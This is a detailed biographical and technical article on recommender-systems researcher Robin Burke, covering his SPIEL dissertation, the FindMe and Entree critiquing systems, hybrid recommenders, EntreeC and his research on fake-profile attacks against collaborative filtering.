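# Robin Burke: his career and his work on recommender systems

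## Burke's training, posts and role in the research community

Robin Burke is a computer scientist who has worked on recommender systems since the mid-1990s. A recommender system is software that picks or ranks items from a large set for a particular person, such as the films on a streaming service's home screen. In the 1990s Burke and his colleagues built the FindMe systems, which let people look for a restaurant or a car by starting from an example and asking for something different. His 2002 survey of hybrid recommenders classified the ways of combining recommendation techniques. He later studied how fake ratings distort recommendations, and his recent research concerns fairness to everyone a recommender affects, including the people whose items it ranks. Until 2026 he chaired the Department of Information Science at the University of Colorado Boulder. In its staff profile, *Robin Burke*,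 the university credits him with helping to found the field. Although this is his employer's description, the chronology supports it, since his first work on recommenders predates the common use of the field's name.

Two techniques, collaborative filtering and content-based recommendation, come up throughout his work. Collaborative filtering recommends items by comparing a user's ratings or behaviour with those of other users. If a reader's scores for twenty novels closely match a stranger's, and the stranger loved a twenty-first, the system suggests that book without needing any information about its plot or author. Content-based recommendation uses the features of the items themselves. A reader who has enjoyed several Swedish police novels gets another one, whatever other readers thought of it.

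Burke came to recommendation from case-based reasoning, another area of artificial intelligence, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and adapting them. A cook does much the same when adapting a recipe for beef with broccoli to use chicken. Kristian Hammond's CHEF, a well-known early case-based reasoning program, retrieved recipes by the cooking goals they satisfied.

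### Yale, Northwestern and the dissertation

Burke earned a BS in computer science at Harvey Mudd College in 1986, an MPhil at Yale in 1990 and a PhD at Northwestern University in 1993. His adviser was Roger Schank, whom Burke's DePaul University faculty page, *Robin Burke, PhD*, calls one of the founders of cognitive science. Schank had left Yale for Northwestern to set up the Institute for the Learning Sciences, where Burke did his doctoral research.

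The institute opened in 1989 with money from Andersen Consulting, and IBM and the telephone company Ameritech gave further support. Its researchers applied artificial intelligence to teaching, usually by having the learner carry out a simulated task. Northwestern University's list of the institute's publications, *Tech Reports Published before 2000*, includes reports on a project that taught geography through simulated travel, a tutoring system for elementary school biology and a tool for building language-learning simulations.

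In 1993 Burke cited his then-unfinished thesis as *Representation, Storage and Retrieval of Stories in a Guided Social Simulation*. That same year, the institute issued his Technical Report 50, which has the same title without "Guided". The report is very probably the finished dissertation, because the institute also issued other students' theses as technical reports.

His project was a program called SPIEL, short for Story Producer for InteractivE Learning. In *Strategic retrieval of tutorial stories*, Burke (1993) describes how new employees of Ameritech Publishing practised selling Yellow Pages advertisements to simulated customers while SPIEL monitored them. It had a library of somewhat under 200 video clips in which experienced salespeople told anecdotes from their own work. It was meant to offer the learner a relevant anecdote at the moment when it would teach something. Unlike a search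 engine, it did not rely on a query, because beginners who are making a mistake often do not know that there is anything to ask.

In one typical clip, a salesperson visits an auto-glass shop and works out an advertisement with the man who runs it, while a woman watches a soap opera and occasionally asks a question. She turns out to be his wife, and she is the one who approves the advertisement and the money. SPIEL could not analyse video, so a person watched each clip and wrote an index for it by hand. The index centred on a failed expectation, in this case the salesperson's belief that the wife was a housewife when she was a business partner. The indexer also recorded the stage of the sale, the size and type of the business, the relationships between the people, and the goals, plans and results that explained the surprise.

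The index described what a clip was about. Burke wrote "storytelling strategies", general rules of the form "tell a story about X when Y", to determine when a clip was worth showing. Under the strategy *Warn about assumption*, the auto-glass clip suits a learner who meets a customer's wife, makes small talk and asks her nothing about the business, since that behaviour suggests the same mistaken belief. The same clip can also show a better approach to a learner who was rude to the wife and lost the sale.

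SPIEL did most of its computation when a clip was added to the library, before any learner used the program. For each strategy that suited the clip, it derived a description of the situation in which the clip would be useful and turned that description into rules. In an example from Burke (1993), *Retrieval strategies for tutorial stories*, a salesman proposes a quarter-page advertisement to a graphic artist who needs one inch, and the artist furiously lectures him about greed. The matching rule applies when a learner is closing a sale with the person who makes the decision and has proposed a very large advertising program. The customer must privately dislike the proposal and stall, either by deferring to someone else or by putting the matter off. The program offers the clip because a learner in that position could waste a long time before discovering the error.

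During the exercise, SPIEL only had to match these rules against events. When a rule matched, a button lit up with a short headline. If the learner pressed it, the clip played between two generated paragraphs, one linking it to what the learner had just done and one suggesting what to do next. The method was practical only because the simulation allowed a limited set of actions, so Burke could describe the useful moments in advance.

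SPIEL differed from ordinary case-based reasoning in two ways that matter for what came later. A problem-solving program must always retrieve a case to adapt, but SPIEL offered a clip only when it had a suitable one, which Burke estimated happened about once in every 10 to 20 actions. SPIEL also did not have to choose a single right answer, so if two experts disagreed about a situation, the learner could watch both.

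Similarity alone was also not enough to judge whether a story was relevant. The strategy *Demonstrate risks* looks for a similar action with the opposite outcome. If a learner keeps chatting after closing a sale and gets away with it, the system offers the story of a salesperson who lost a sale through a careless remark at that point. Burke concluded that new uses of case retrieval would need new measures of fitness, with similarity as only one component. He based this conclusion on the design and its worked examples. The paper contains no measurement of whether learners who watched the clips became better at selling.

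Decades later, in an interview for the podcast *Data Skeptic*, Burke said that his dissertation had already dealt with a problem that people would now probably call recommendation, according to *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*, a 2026 post on the site Recommender-Systems.com. The description is partly fair, because SPIEL chose items from a fixed library for a particular person without being asked, as a recommender does. But it did not use the behaviour of other learners and had no record of anyone's tastes. Like Burke's next systems, it relied on explicit knowledge of which item would meet which need, an approach the field came to call knowledge-based recommendation.

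### Chicago, California, DePaul and Boulder

After his doctorate, Burke became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Chicago, where he worked with Hammond, who wrote CHEF. Their collaboration produced the FindMe systems and FAQ Finder, which answered questions by searching files of frequently asked questions. It also produced a case-based program for teaching cardiac auscultation, the skill of diagnosing by listening to the heart. Burke then held positions at the University of California, Irvine, and at California State University, Fullerton. Around the time of the Irvine post, he was also affiliated with the company Recommender.com.

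The Boulder profile lists these posts, and an earlier one at University College Dublin, without years. Burke's publications roughly date some of them, but not the Dublin post. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Robin D. Burke*, lists papers with Hammond from 1994 to 1998 and a 1999 paper on the Wasabi Personal Shopper, an online shopping recommender. His first paper with Bamshad Mobasher of DePaul University in Chicago, who became his most frequent co-author, dates from 2003.

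At DePaul, Burke taught in the School of Computing and co-directed the Center for Web Intelligence. During this period he did his research on manipulated ratings and wrote his first papers on recommendation with several stakeholders, the parties whom recommendations affect. He also belonged to the university's digital humanities centre, Studio χ. He, John Shanahan and Ana Lucic wrote *Reading Chicago Reading*, a quantitative study of a recurring literary program, and related papers on library circulation. The National Endowment for the Humanities, the National Science Foundation, the Fulbright Commission and the MacArthur Foundation have funded his work.

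He moved to Boulder in 2019 and later chaired its Department of Information Science. His group there is called That Recommender Systems Lab. According to a later university profile, he has published more than 200 peer-reviewed articles.

### The appointment in Dublin

In February 2026 University College Dublin (UCD) advertised for a director of its new AI institute, with a closing date in late March (*Academic Director of the UCD AI Institute and Professor of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The post was new and came with a full professorship. On 6 August the recruitment firm Perrett Laver announced Burke's appointment (*Professor Robin Burke appointed as Director, UCD AI Institute*, 2026). His chair is in computer science.

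The institute opened in mid-October, during a European Commission summit on AI in science that UCD was hosting. Kitson (2026) reported on 16 October, in *AI engineers and researchers to advance discovery across humanities and the sciences*, that the institute will centre on an "AI Design Studio", a team of engineers who will work with researchers in fields such as medicine, agriculture and the humanities. Specialists in ethics and compliance will support them. Burke told Kitson that researchers should not have to become AI specialists to benefit from AI, and that a university, being independent, has a duty to examine the technology critically. He wants the institute to study AI's sustainability and the worry that AI erodes critical thinking.

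In Perrett Laver's notice of his appointment, Burke said, "I lived through AI booms before," and described the task as extracting valuable innovations "from the slag heap of marketing and hype".

Burke had evidently left Boulder by the time of the launch, since Kitson calls him its former chair. But Kitson also writes that he will lead the institute, and neither that article nor the August notice gives a starting date, so it is unclear whether he had begun work in Dublin by mid-October.

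### RecSys, workshops and students

The field's main conference is RecSys, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has held every year since 2007. Burke had a paper at the first one. The dblp database lists him as one of five editors of the proceedings in 2009, when the conference was in New York, and one of four in 2011, when it was in Chicago, his home city at the time. A conference's chairs normally edit its proceedings, so he probably had a senior organising role in both years.

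The workshops Burke helped to organise at RecSys reflect the change in his interests. The 2017 workshop was on "value-aware" and multistakeholder recommendation, the 2019 one on recommendation in multistakeholder environments, and the 2021 one on synthetic data and simulation. In 2022 he co-organised the fifth FAccTRec, a workshop on responsible recommendation named for fairness, accountability and transparency. The lab had five papers at the main conference in 2025, according to Burke's Bluesky page.

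He has done similar work at UMAP, the ACM conference on user modeling, adaptation and personalization. He co-edited its 2020 proceedings and has repeatedly helped run its fairness workshop, which was held for the seventh time in 2025. He was also a guest editor of two special issues of the journal *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*, one on user interfaces for recommenders (2012) and one on fair, accountable and transparent recommendation (2021).

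University pages confirm that Burke has supervised two doctoral students, Nasim Sonboli and Amanda Aird. Sonboli completed a master's degree in predictive analytics at DePaul in June 2016 and stayed for a doctorate under Burke, according to DePaul's web pages. Her papers with Burke, which begin in 2018, are mostly about fairness. Aird came to Boulder with a master's degree in business analytics from the University of Iowa and joined Burke's lab as a doctoral student, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's page *Amanda Aird*. In 2023 she was first author of two papers with him on social choice, the study of rules, such as voting rules, that turn several parties' preferences into one decision.

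Several other junior researchers published with Burke often enough to suggest that he supervised them too, among them Himan Abdollahpouri, Masoud Mansoury and Fatemeh Vahedian during his DePaul years and Jessie Smith at Boulder. Co-authorship does not prove supervision, though, and Mobasher, who also co-wrote many of the DePaul papers, may have been the adviser or a co-adviser.

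## FindMe and Entree: finding things by example and critique

After SPIEL, which served learners who did not realise they had anything to ask, Burke worked next on systems for people who want something they cannot describe but would recognise on sight. For example, a visitor looking for dinner in a strange city may struggle to say what makes a favourite restaurant at home so good, but when shown a particular restaurant can usually tell at once that it costs too much or looks too noisy.

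Online catalogues in the 1990s mostly required customers to describe what they wanted by filling in a form or typing search words. In *The Wasabi Personal Shopper*, Burke (1999) complained that this frustrated anyone without an exact product in mind. Even searching for an exact name could fail. In one software catalogue, a search for "Windows NT Workstation" returned over a thousand products, because product descriptions often mention the operating systems a program works with.

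As a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago, Burke worked with Hammond, Benjamin Young and several others on an alternative, programs they called FindMe systems. The user starts from an example, and the program suggests something like it. The user can then say what should be different, such as "cheaper" or "quieter", and the program makes a new suggestion. This kind of reply is called a critique, or in early papers also a tweak.

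The group built FindMe systems for choosing cars, films, restaurants, stereos and apartments (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1997, *The FindMe approach to assisted browsing*). The film system, PickAFlick, ran more than one retrieval strategy and showed the results side by side. Burke, Hammond and Young (1996) use RentMe, which helped people find rental apartments in the Chicago area, as the main example in *Knowledge-Based Navigation of Complex Information Spaces*. They call such programs "tour guides" to data because users should also learn how the options are laid out. Someone new to Chicago may not know how much space a given rent buys, and can find out by looking at a few apartments and asking the system for changes.

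### How a critique leads to the next suggestion

Each request starts from one item, the source. If the user wants only something similar, the program retrieves a large set of candidates from its database, sorts them by similarity to the source and displays the top few. If the user critiques the source, the program also filters the candidates before sorting them. When the user clicks "Nicer", for example, it looks up how nice the source is and rejects every candidate that is not nicer.

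To do this, the program needs a definition of similarity, and similarity depends on what a person is trying to do. Burke points out that a shoe is like a hammer if you need something to bang with, but not if you need to pull out nails. FindMe systems therefore have a separate measure for each goal a shopper is likely to have. Two restaurants with the same prices count as fully similar on price, even if one has much better food.

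The group tried complicated ways of combining these measures, but found that it could treat the goals separately and rank them in a fixed order. For Entree, the restaurant system, the order was cuisine, price, quality, and atmosphere. Cuisine came first because it largely determines what the other features mean, so a very good French restaurant is not really comparable to a very good burger joint.

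The sort then works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. The program puts the candidates into buckets by their similarity to the source on the first goal, with the most similar ranked highest. It then splits each bucket in the same way by the second goal, and so on down the list.

Suppose that the source is an invented restaurant, the Lemon Leaf, which serves very good Thai food in a quiet room at $$$ prices. The user clicks "Less $$", and the database holds these five candidates:

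| Restaurant | Cuisine | Price | Quality | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid Room | Thai | $$$ | Very good | Quiet |
| Basil House | Thai | $$ | Very good | Lively |
| Siam Corner | Thai | $$ | Very good | Quiet |
| Mango Tree | Thai | $ | Good | Quiet |
| Hanoi Kitchen | Vietnamese | $$ | Excellent | Quiet |

The filter removes the Orchid Room, which matches the Lemon Leaf in every respect but is no cheaper. The other four go into buckets as follows, if we assume that a price nearer to the original counts as more similar:

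| Goal | First bucket | Second bucket | Third bucket | Fourth bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | Basil House, Siam Corner, Mango Tree | Hanoi Kitchen | | |
| Price | Basil House, Siam Corner | Mango Tree | Hanoi Kitchen | |
| Quality | Basil House, Siam Corner | Mango Tree | Hanoi Kitchen | |
| Atmosphere | Siam Corner | Basil House | Mango Tree | Hanoi Kitchen |

Siam Corner comes first. The only two restaurants still tied are equal in quality, so atmosphere separates them. Hanoi Kitchen has the best food of the four but comes last because nothing lower in the order can make up for a difference in cuisine. It might have come first in a system that added up weighted scores, the more usual method in case-based reasoning. In *Hybrid Recommender Systems* (2002), Burke prefers the fixed order because it is much simpler to design and its results are easier to predict.

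The method also saves work. If the screen has room for only three restaurants, the program can discard Hanoi Kitchen after the first step, because the first bucket already holds three better matches.

The word "tweak" comes from the adaptation step of case-based reasoning, but a shopping program cannot change a restaurant or create a wine to suit the customer, so a FindMe critique starts another retrieval.

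### Entree

The group built Entree as a restaurant guide for people attending the 1996 Democratic National Convention in Chicago. It went online that July and stayed up as a public website long after the convention. The Office of Naval Research funded the work, and Robin Hunicke designed the interface, according to Burke's *Semantic ratings and heuristic similarity for collaborative filtering* (2000).

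The design suited out-of-town visitors, who could start from a restaurant they knew in any of eight cities, including Atlanta, New York and San Francisco, and have Entree suggest restaurants in Chicago. A visitor without an example could fill in a form and ask for, say, "inexpensive traditional Mexican". *Entree Chicago Recommendation Data* (1999), Burke's description of the published usage data, explains these options and what each button means.

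After the first page, every step took a single click. Entree displayed one main suggestion and a few similar restaurants, with buttons for "Less $$", "Nicer", "More Traditional", "More Creative", "Livelier", "Quieter" and "Change Cuisine". Users could also move to another restaurant on the list. The designers also planned a "closer" critique, but the public version did not use it.

In one session that Burke describes, the user starts from Chinois on Main, Wolfgang Puck's restaurant in Santa Monica. Entree suggests Yoshi's Cafe, a Chicago restaurant that also combines Asian and French influences. The user clicks "Less $$" and gets Lulu's, which is cheaper and serves creative Asian food but lacks the French influence. This can happen even though cuisine is the most important goal, because Entree applies the critique before any of the goals. It removes every restaurant that is not cheaper, then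 looks for the closest cuisine among the rest. The user learns that this mixture is hard to find in Chicago at a lower price.

To make the first connection, Entree used a network of about 150 cuisines, with links between related ones, which recorded that "Pacific New Wave" cooking has Asian and French components. The similarity of two cuisines was the inverse of the distance between them in the network. For instance, if Thai and Vietnamese were each one link away from a general "Asian" category, they would be two links apart. In the simplest form of this rule, their similarity would be 1/2, while the similarity between Thai and a cuisine six links away would be 1/6. Entree's actual measures returned a small range of whole numbers.

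Burke calls the rest of Entree's knowledge "fairly shallow". Other things being equal, Entree counted a cheaper or more highly rated restaurant as better. The restaurant descriptions came from the text of an existing guide.

Entree kept no user profile. Its recommendations depended only on the restaurant on the screen and the button the user clicked, so a vegetarian choosing dinner for a steak-loving friend could start from a steakhouse and get other steakhouses. But Entree also ignored earlier critiques, so a user who clicked "Less $$" and then "Nicer" might end up somewhere as expensive as the restaurant they had first rejected.

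### The Wasabi Personal Shopper

The research systems were each built from scratch, in various programming languages and with their own small databases. The Wasabi Personal Shopper, which Burke described in 1999, was his attempt to turn them into one commercial product that could work with any catalogue. Its core program contained no product knowledge, which the developers supplied separately for each catalogue, including the goals and their order.

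Its first catalogue was VintageExchange, a planned website where people would trade wines from their own cellars. The usual order of goals was wine type, price, quality, flavour, body, finish and drinkability. The developers also provided a "money no object" strategy, which left out price.

Burke illustrates it with an imaginary customer who has just drunk the last bottle of a 1994 Pinot Noir and clicks "Find similar". The program lists ten more Pinot Noirs, and the first has a slightly higher rating but costs $45. The customer clicks "Less $$" and gets a wine that is $10 cheaper, still has a high rating, and has the same smooth texture and long finish.

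The new product did not scale well. FindMe systems had always retrieved far more candidates than they needed so that enough would remain after filtering. This was reasonably fast when the catalogue was already in memory. But commercial catalogues were in relational databases, which store products as rows in tables, so the program had to fetch every candidate row and copy it into memory before rejecting most of them. Some requests took more than ten minutes.

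The solution was to have the database do most of the filtering. For each goal, the program wrote a condition that a similar product should meet, then combined the conditions into one query. If the query returned too few products, the program dropped the condition for the least important goal and tried again. A critique also became a condition, but the program could never drop it.

For the $45 Pinot Noir, a simplified query might search for a Pinot Noir that costs less than $45, has a rating close to 95 and tastes similar. If there is no such bottle, the system drops the flavour condition first and then the rating condition. This fits the bucket sort well, because the sort would have ranked products that fail only on a minor goal next anyway.

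The method was still crude, because a query with four conditions might find nothing while the same query with three would often return thousands of products. Burke was considering giving each goal a series of progressively looser conditions, so that the program could relax a requirement without dropping it.

Recommending wine also took more knowledge than recommending restaurants. VintageExchange had about 2,400 Pinot Noirs, many with the same price and rating, and they often differed only in their tasting notes. The developers identified the common terms for flavour, body, finish and how to drink the wine, and the words for quantity and quality. The program could then reduce "a lovely fragrant explosion of cherry and raspberry" to two entries, one for each fruit. Each entry recorded a large quantity and two words of praise, and the program packed it into a 32-bit number that it could compare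 quickly with others. Burke admits that this "loses the poetry of the original", but the entries kept enough information to match one wine with another.

Much of the product was unfinished when Burke described it. The retrieval engine was in its final form, but the developers still had to write each catalogue's configuration files by hand, and tools to let a shop's own marketing staff do this were only planned. He also wanted to offer shops a report on the "holes" in their stock, where many customers made the same critique and found nothing.

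### The evidence and the costs

There is little direct evidence of how well the FindMe systems worked. Burke refers to "informal evaluations" in which users agreed that the suggestions were similar to what they had entered, and he says that critiquing proved a natural way to narrow a search. But he does not say how many people took part or compare the systems with an ordinary search form. People did use Entree, whose web server recorded 50,672 sessions between September 1996 and April 1999. It is less clear how often they found somewhere to eat, because a user who stopped clicking may have been satisfied or may have given up.

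Later researchers tested critiquing more carefully, on systems of their own. In *Dynamic Critiquing* (2004), James Reilly and colleagues started from a recommender "in the image of Entree" and added compound critiques, which change several features at once. McCarthy, McGinty and colleagues reported a large user study of that method in *On the Evaluation of Dynamic Critiquing* (2005). In *On the Evolution of Critiquing Recommenders* (2011), McGinty and Reilly concluded that a decade of research had demonstrated the benefits of recommenders that accept critiques. Both had helped to develop the method, so they were not neutral judges, and the research they had in mind is stronger evidence about critiquing in general than about Entree. Rana, Sanner and colleagues ran another user study and analysed cases where critiquing fails in *User Experience and The Role of Personalization in Critiquing-Based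 Conversational Recommendation* (2023).

Entree's algorithm could trap users in a loop. Suppose that "Less $$" leads from restaurant A to restaurant B, and "Nicer" leads from B back to A. A third restaurant might suit the user better than either, but the user will never see it if it is never the closest match. McSherry and Aha, in *The Ins and Outs of Critiquing* (2007), point out that suitable products may be unreachable by any sequence of critiques. A system could avoid such loops by not repeating earlier suggestions, but then a user who looked at cheaper options and disliked them could not go back to the one that was acceptable. Entree could not have done this anyway, because it did not store its earlier suggestions. It did show a short list of similar restaurants, which gave users another way out of the loop.

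The strongest argument for knowledge-based recommendation is that it works without first collecting ratings. Collaborative filtering has a ramp-up problem, now usually called cold start. It has little to offer new users, and cannot easily recommend new items, until ratings have accumulated. Entree could recommend a restaurant on its opening night if someone had entered the restaurant's features, and it gave first-time visitors the same quality of advice as regulars. Its recommendations also didn't depend on a user's past tastes. Burke gives the example of a steak-eater who becomes a vegetarian. A recommender that learns from ratings will keep suggesting steakhouses until enough new ratings come in.

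The drawback is that somebody has to supply the knowledge. According to Burke, a system like Entree needs knowledge about the items, for instance that Thai food is a kind of Asian food. It also needs knowledge of how items meet needs, so that it can offer a quiet restaurant with an ocean view to someone planning a romantic dinner. Finally, it needs information about the user, which he considers the hardest part. Entree's users provided most of that themselves through their starting points and critiques.

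Knowledge entered by hand also does not grow with use. Collaborative filtering can reveal that people who like free jazz also enjoy avant-garde classical music, even if the system's designers never suspected it. A FindMe system can make that connection only if its designers thought of it first.

Ties were a more immediate problem once Entree was in operation. Its measures were coarse, so a search sometimes ended with many restaurants tied. The screen had room for only a few, which Entree chose essentially at random, so some equally good restaurants never appeared. More detailed restaurant data or finer measures would have helped, but both required more of the knowledge that was hard to acquire. Burke found an easier source of information in the behaviour of other users, which he used to break ties in a later version called EntreeC.

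## Combining recommendation techniques and resisting manipulated ratings

By 2002 Burke thought that every recommendation technique had weaknesses that some other technique lacked, and he saw Entree's trouble with ties as one example. Collaborative filtering learns from its users but has the ramp-up problem, whereas Entree worked from the start but never learned. A system that used both techniques might start well and still improve.

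Fixing a problem in a single recommendation technique often creates another. For example, a program can give ratings less weight as they age, which would help a steak-eater who has turned vegetarian. But Burke points out that if someone reads about earthquakes only when a big one strikes, those ratings would have lost their weight by the time of the next one.

Most researchers who combined techniques paired collaborative filtering with content-based recommendation. Such a system can recommend a new item from its description before anyone has rated it. It can still do little for a new user, because both techniques learn from that user's ratings. Burke thought knowledge-based recommendation was a good technique to combine with others because it needs no ratings.

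### Seven ways to build a hybrid

A hybrid recommender combines two or more recommendation techniques. In his 2002 survey, Burke sorted existing hybrids into seven groups by how they combined the techniques.

A weighted hybrid adds up the scores from its components. P-Tango, a recommender for an online newspaper, gave collaborative and content-based scores equal weight at first and adjusted the weights as its predictions proved right or wrong. This method's weakness is that it applies the same weights to every item, although collaborative filtering works poorly for articles that few people have rated.

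A switching hybrid uses one technique at a time. The news recommender DailyLearner tried a content-based method first and switched to collaborative filtering if the first method's confidence was too low. Collaborative filtering could find stories that shared little vocabulary with the user's earlier reading. Someone following the Microsoft antitrust trial might get a story about the merger of AOL and Time Warner, because other readers interested in corporate power had rated stories on both subjects highly. The designer of a switching hybrid has to decide when it should switch, which adds a possible source of error.

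A mixed hybrid presents suggestions from several techniques together. PTV did this to fill a personal television schedule, which had room for many suggestions.

Feature combination gives ratings and item features to a single algorithm. Basu, Hirsh and Cohen tried it on films, using a program that learns rules. Their system was more precise than collaborative filtering alone, but only after they had chosen the film features by hand.

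The remaining methods (cascade, feature augmentation and meta-level) run one technique after the other, so the order matters. For example, a news site might combine a content-based recommender, which analyzes the words in articles, with a collaborative one, which compares readers' ratings.

In a cascade, the content-based recommender ranks the articles and the collaborative one only breaks ties. If the content-based recommender ranks a football report below an article on trade, the report stays there, however much similar readers enjoyed it.

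In feature augmentation, the content-based recommender rates the articles, and the site adds those ratings to the collaborative database as if they came from another reader. This gives a new article a rating as soon as it appears. The GroupLens research team used a similar method for Usenet discussion groups, with simple programs called "filterbots" that rated messages on criteria such as the number of spelling errors.

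In a meta-level hybrid, the content-based recommender builds a model of each reader's interests, such as a list of weighted words, and the collaborative recommender compares these models instead of ratings. Two readers can then count as similar even if they have never read the same article.

Burke advised choosing a hybrid method according to how its components compared. If one component was better for every kind of item, the hybrid should limit the harm the weaker one could do, as a cascade does. If each was better for some items, a switching hybrid was the natural choice, provided the system could determine which component to use.

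He also counted the possible ways to pair four techniques: collaborative, content-based, knowledge-based and demographic recommendation, the last of which relies on users' personal attributes. The order of the techniques makes no difference in four of the methods for combining them, so each of those methods allows six pairs. The three sequential methods allow twelve each. Burke ruled out seven of these 60 combinations as impossible or redundant, which left 53, and found that researchers had explored only 14. All but three of the 39 untried hybrids involved knowledge-based or demographic recommendation. Burke blamed this partly on the ready supply of ratings databases, which made collaborative and content-based recommendation easier to study.

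The preprint's conclusion instead gives 41 possible hybrids and six methods, omitting the cascade. Those figures are probably left over from an earlier draft, because the body of the paper lists the 53 possible hybrids in a table.

### EntreeC

Burke's own contribution to the neglected combinations of techniques was EntreeC, a cascade of knowledge-based recommendation and collaborative filtering. It ran the same search as Entree, then used other users' opinions to rank any restaurants that were still tied. Burke rejected the methods that would have given collaborative filtering the main role because he wanted each suggestion to remain a direct response to the user's last critique.

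He illustrates the effect with a thought experiment. A visitor starts from Greens, a San Francisco restaurant with Californian and vegetarian food, and EntreeC suggests 302 West, which serves Californian food and seafood. The visitor, a vegetarian, asks for another cuisine. Once enough people have done the same, EntreeC can break the tie differently, and the next visitor who starts from Greens gets Jane's, a vegetarian restaurant.

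EntreeC still applies Entree's own ranking first, so users whose tastes change are not stuck with recommendations based on their past choices. But it cannot make the unexpected jumps between genres that collaborative filtering is good at, because it uses other users' opinions only to reorder restaurants that Entree has ranked as equally suitable.

Entree had never asked anyone for ratings, so Burke had to infer them from three years of the web server's logs. Most of the roughly 50,000 sessions had fewer than ten actions. Entree did not identify returning visitors. A session was simply a run of requests from one internet address, ending after ten minutes without activity. Burke converted the actions to numbers as follows:

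| Action | Interpretation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a restaurant as the starting point | The user probably likes it | 1.0 |
| Ending the session at a restaurant | The user found a suitable place, or gave up | 0.8 |
| Browsing to another restaurant on the list | The user is moving away without saying why | -0.5 |
| Critiquing the restaurant | The user has found something wrong with it | -1.0 |

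The numbers allow ordinary collaborative filtering, but they discard the reason for each rejection. Suppose Alice clicks "Less $$" for a restaurant called Chez Frou-Frou, and Bob clicks "Nicer". Both clicks become -1.0, so the system takes them as evidence that Alice and Bob have similar tastes, even though she finds the place too expensive and he finds it not good enough.

Burke compared three ways of measuring the similarity between users. The first, correlation between numeric ratings, wrongly counts Alice and Bob as similar. The second, the sparse method, counts two reactions as a match only if both users took the same action at the same restaurant. This avoids that mistake but treats Alice and Bob's opposite complaints as unrelated.

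The third, which he called heuristic similarity, used a table of scores for every pair of actions. Identical actions scored 1 and opposites such as "Livelier" and "Quieter" scored -1. "Nicer" and "Quieter" scored 0.5, since someone who wants one may well want the other. The similarity of two users was the average score over the restaurants both had rated. "Less $$" and "Nicer" scored -1, so Chez Frou-Frou now counts against a match between Alice and Bob.

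A longer invented example shows how much the choice matters:

| Restaurant | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe Milano | Started here | | | Stopped here |
| Chez Frou-Frou | Less $$ | Nicer | Less $$ | Less $$ |
| Chez Nouvelle | Less $$ | More Traditional | Stopped here | |
| El Gato | More Creative | Nicer | More Creative | |
| La Italia | Livelier | More Traditional | Started here | More Creative |
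| Le Expense | Less $$ | Nicer | | |
| Ribs R Us | Nicer | Nicer | Livelier | Quieter |

Correlation gives Bob a perfect score of 1.00 as a match for Alice because they rejected the same six restaurants. The sparse method ranks Carol highest because she shares two exact reactions with Alice, although she also seems to like two places that Alice rejected. Heuristic similarity ranks Dan highest. He has rated only four of the restaurants, but two of his reactions score 1 against Alice's and the other two score 0.5.

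### How well the tie-breaking worked

To test the methods on real sessions, Burke split the logs into two halves of about 25,000 sessions each. One half supplied the other users' opinions. He selected the roughly 200 sessions in the second half in which someone had rated at least 15 restaurants. For each session, he mixed one restaurant the user had apparently liked with six the user had rejected. The program received up to eight of the user's other ratings and had to pick the liked restaurant out of the seven. He repeated the procedure with five different splits of the logs.

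A random guess would be right about 14% of the time. Heuristic similarity was right 38% of the time with four ratings and 42% with eight. Correlation did better than the sparse method, but both beat a simple average of everyone's ratings by less than ten percentage points. In shorter sessions, where the program had fewer restaurants to choose from, heuristic similarity again did best.

Correlation worked significantly better when Burke reduced his graded scale of four ratings to like and dislike. He thought he had been wrong to treat browsing away as a milder rejection than a critique. Someone who asks for a similar but cheaper restaurant has found something to like about the first one, while someone who moves on may have found nothing.

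The results are good evidence that the reasons behind people's clicks carry useful information, but weaker evidence of how well EntreeC would work as a product. The seven restaurants in each trial came from one user's session and had not necessarily tied in an Entree search, and some of the "liked" restaurants may have been the places where people gave up. Users who looked at 15 restaurants in one sitting were also unusual.

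Burke was unsure whether long-term data would have improved his results. A site that recognised returning visitors could build fuller profiles, so his figures might be a lower bound. But ratings from many visits would mix business lunches with anniversary dinners, whereas a single session usually has one purpose.

The heuristic method also required some of the work EntreeC was meant to avoid, because Burke had to write the table of scores by hand. Whether a score was positive or negative mattered a great deal, but its exact size made little difference. He conceded that this approach would not scale to systems with more complicated choices.

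In 2007 Burke published a much broader comparison of 41 implemented hybrids, built from four techniques and all seven methods. Cascades and feature augmentation worked well, especially when one component was stronger than the other. This supported his 2002 suggestion that such pairs need a method that limits the weaker component's influence.

In his Data Skeptic interview of July 2026, Burke said that other researchers had since built some of the combinations he had once considered impractical, according to *Robin Burke on Social Choice for Fair Recommendations*. The same post says that using all available signals now "sounds almost obvious", while in 2002 researchers often treated the techniques as separate camps. In Burke's terms, a system that feeds ratings, item features and other signals into one model is a feature combination hybrid.

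### Fake profiles

EntreeC treated users' clicks as honest opinions, but some users try to mislead a recommender that learns from them. For example, an author might open several accounts to promote a book or bury a competitor's. O'Mahony and colleagues, and Lam and Riedl, had already shown that fake profiles could distort collaborative filtering. Burke studied the problem at DePaul with Mobasher and a group that included Runa Bhaumik and Chad Williams, with support from the National Science Foundation's Cyber Trust program.

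Recommenders are hard to protect from manipulation because they are supposed to change in response to strangers. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a workshop paper from January 2005, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues observed that in most information systems, an unknown user who could alter the system's behaviour would be an intruder. A recommender's operator instead has to work out which profiles are dishonest.

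*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, gives a small example of how fake profiles can change a prediction. A book site predicts that a reader will rate a book 2 out of 5, based on the most similar genuine user. After someone adds three fake profiles that praise the book, one of them becomes the reader's closest match and the prediction rises to 5.

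The group mainly measured harm by prediction shift, the change in an item's predicted rating after an attack. This measure can mislead on its own, because an item that rises from fiftieth place to thirtieth may still never appear on anyone's screen, so the group also measured how often the promoted item entered the list of top recommendations.

Burke and colleagues proposed a more general measure for attackers with several aims, such as promoting one item while keeping its rivals off the list. Each possible outcome k has a value w(k) to the attacker and a probability P(k). The system's expected utility to the attacker is the sum of w(k) × P(k) over all outcomes, and the payoff of an attack is how much it raises that sum.

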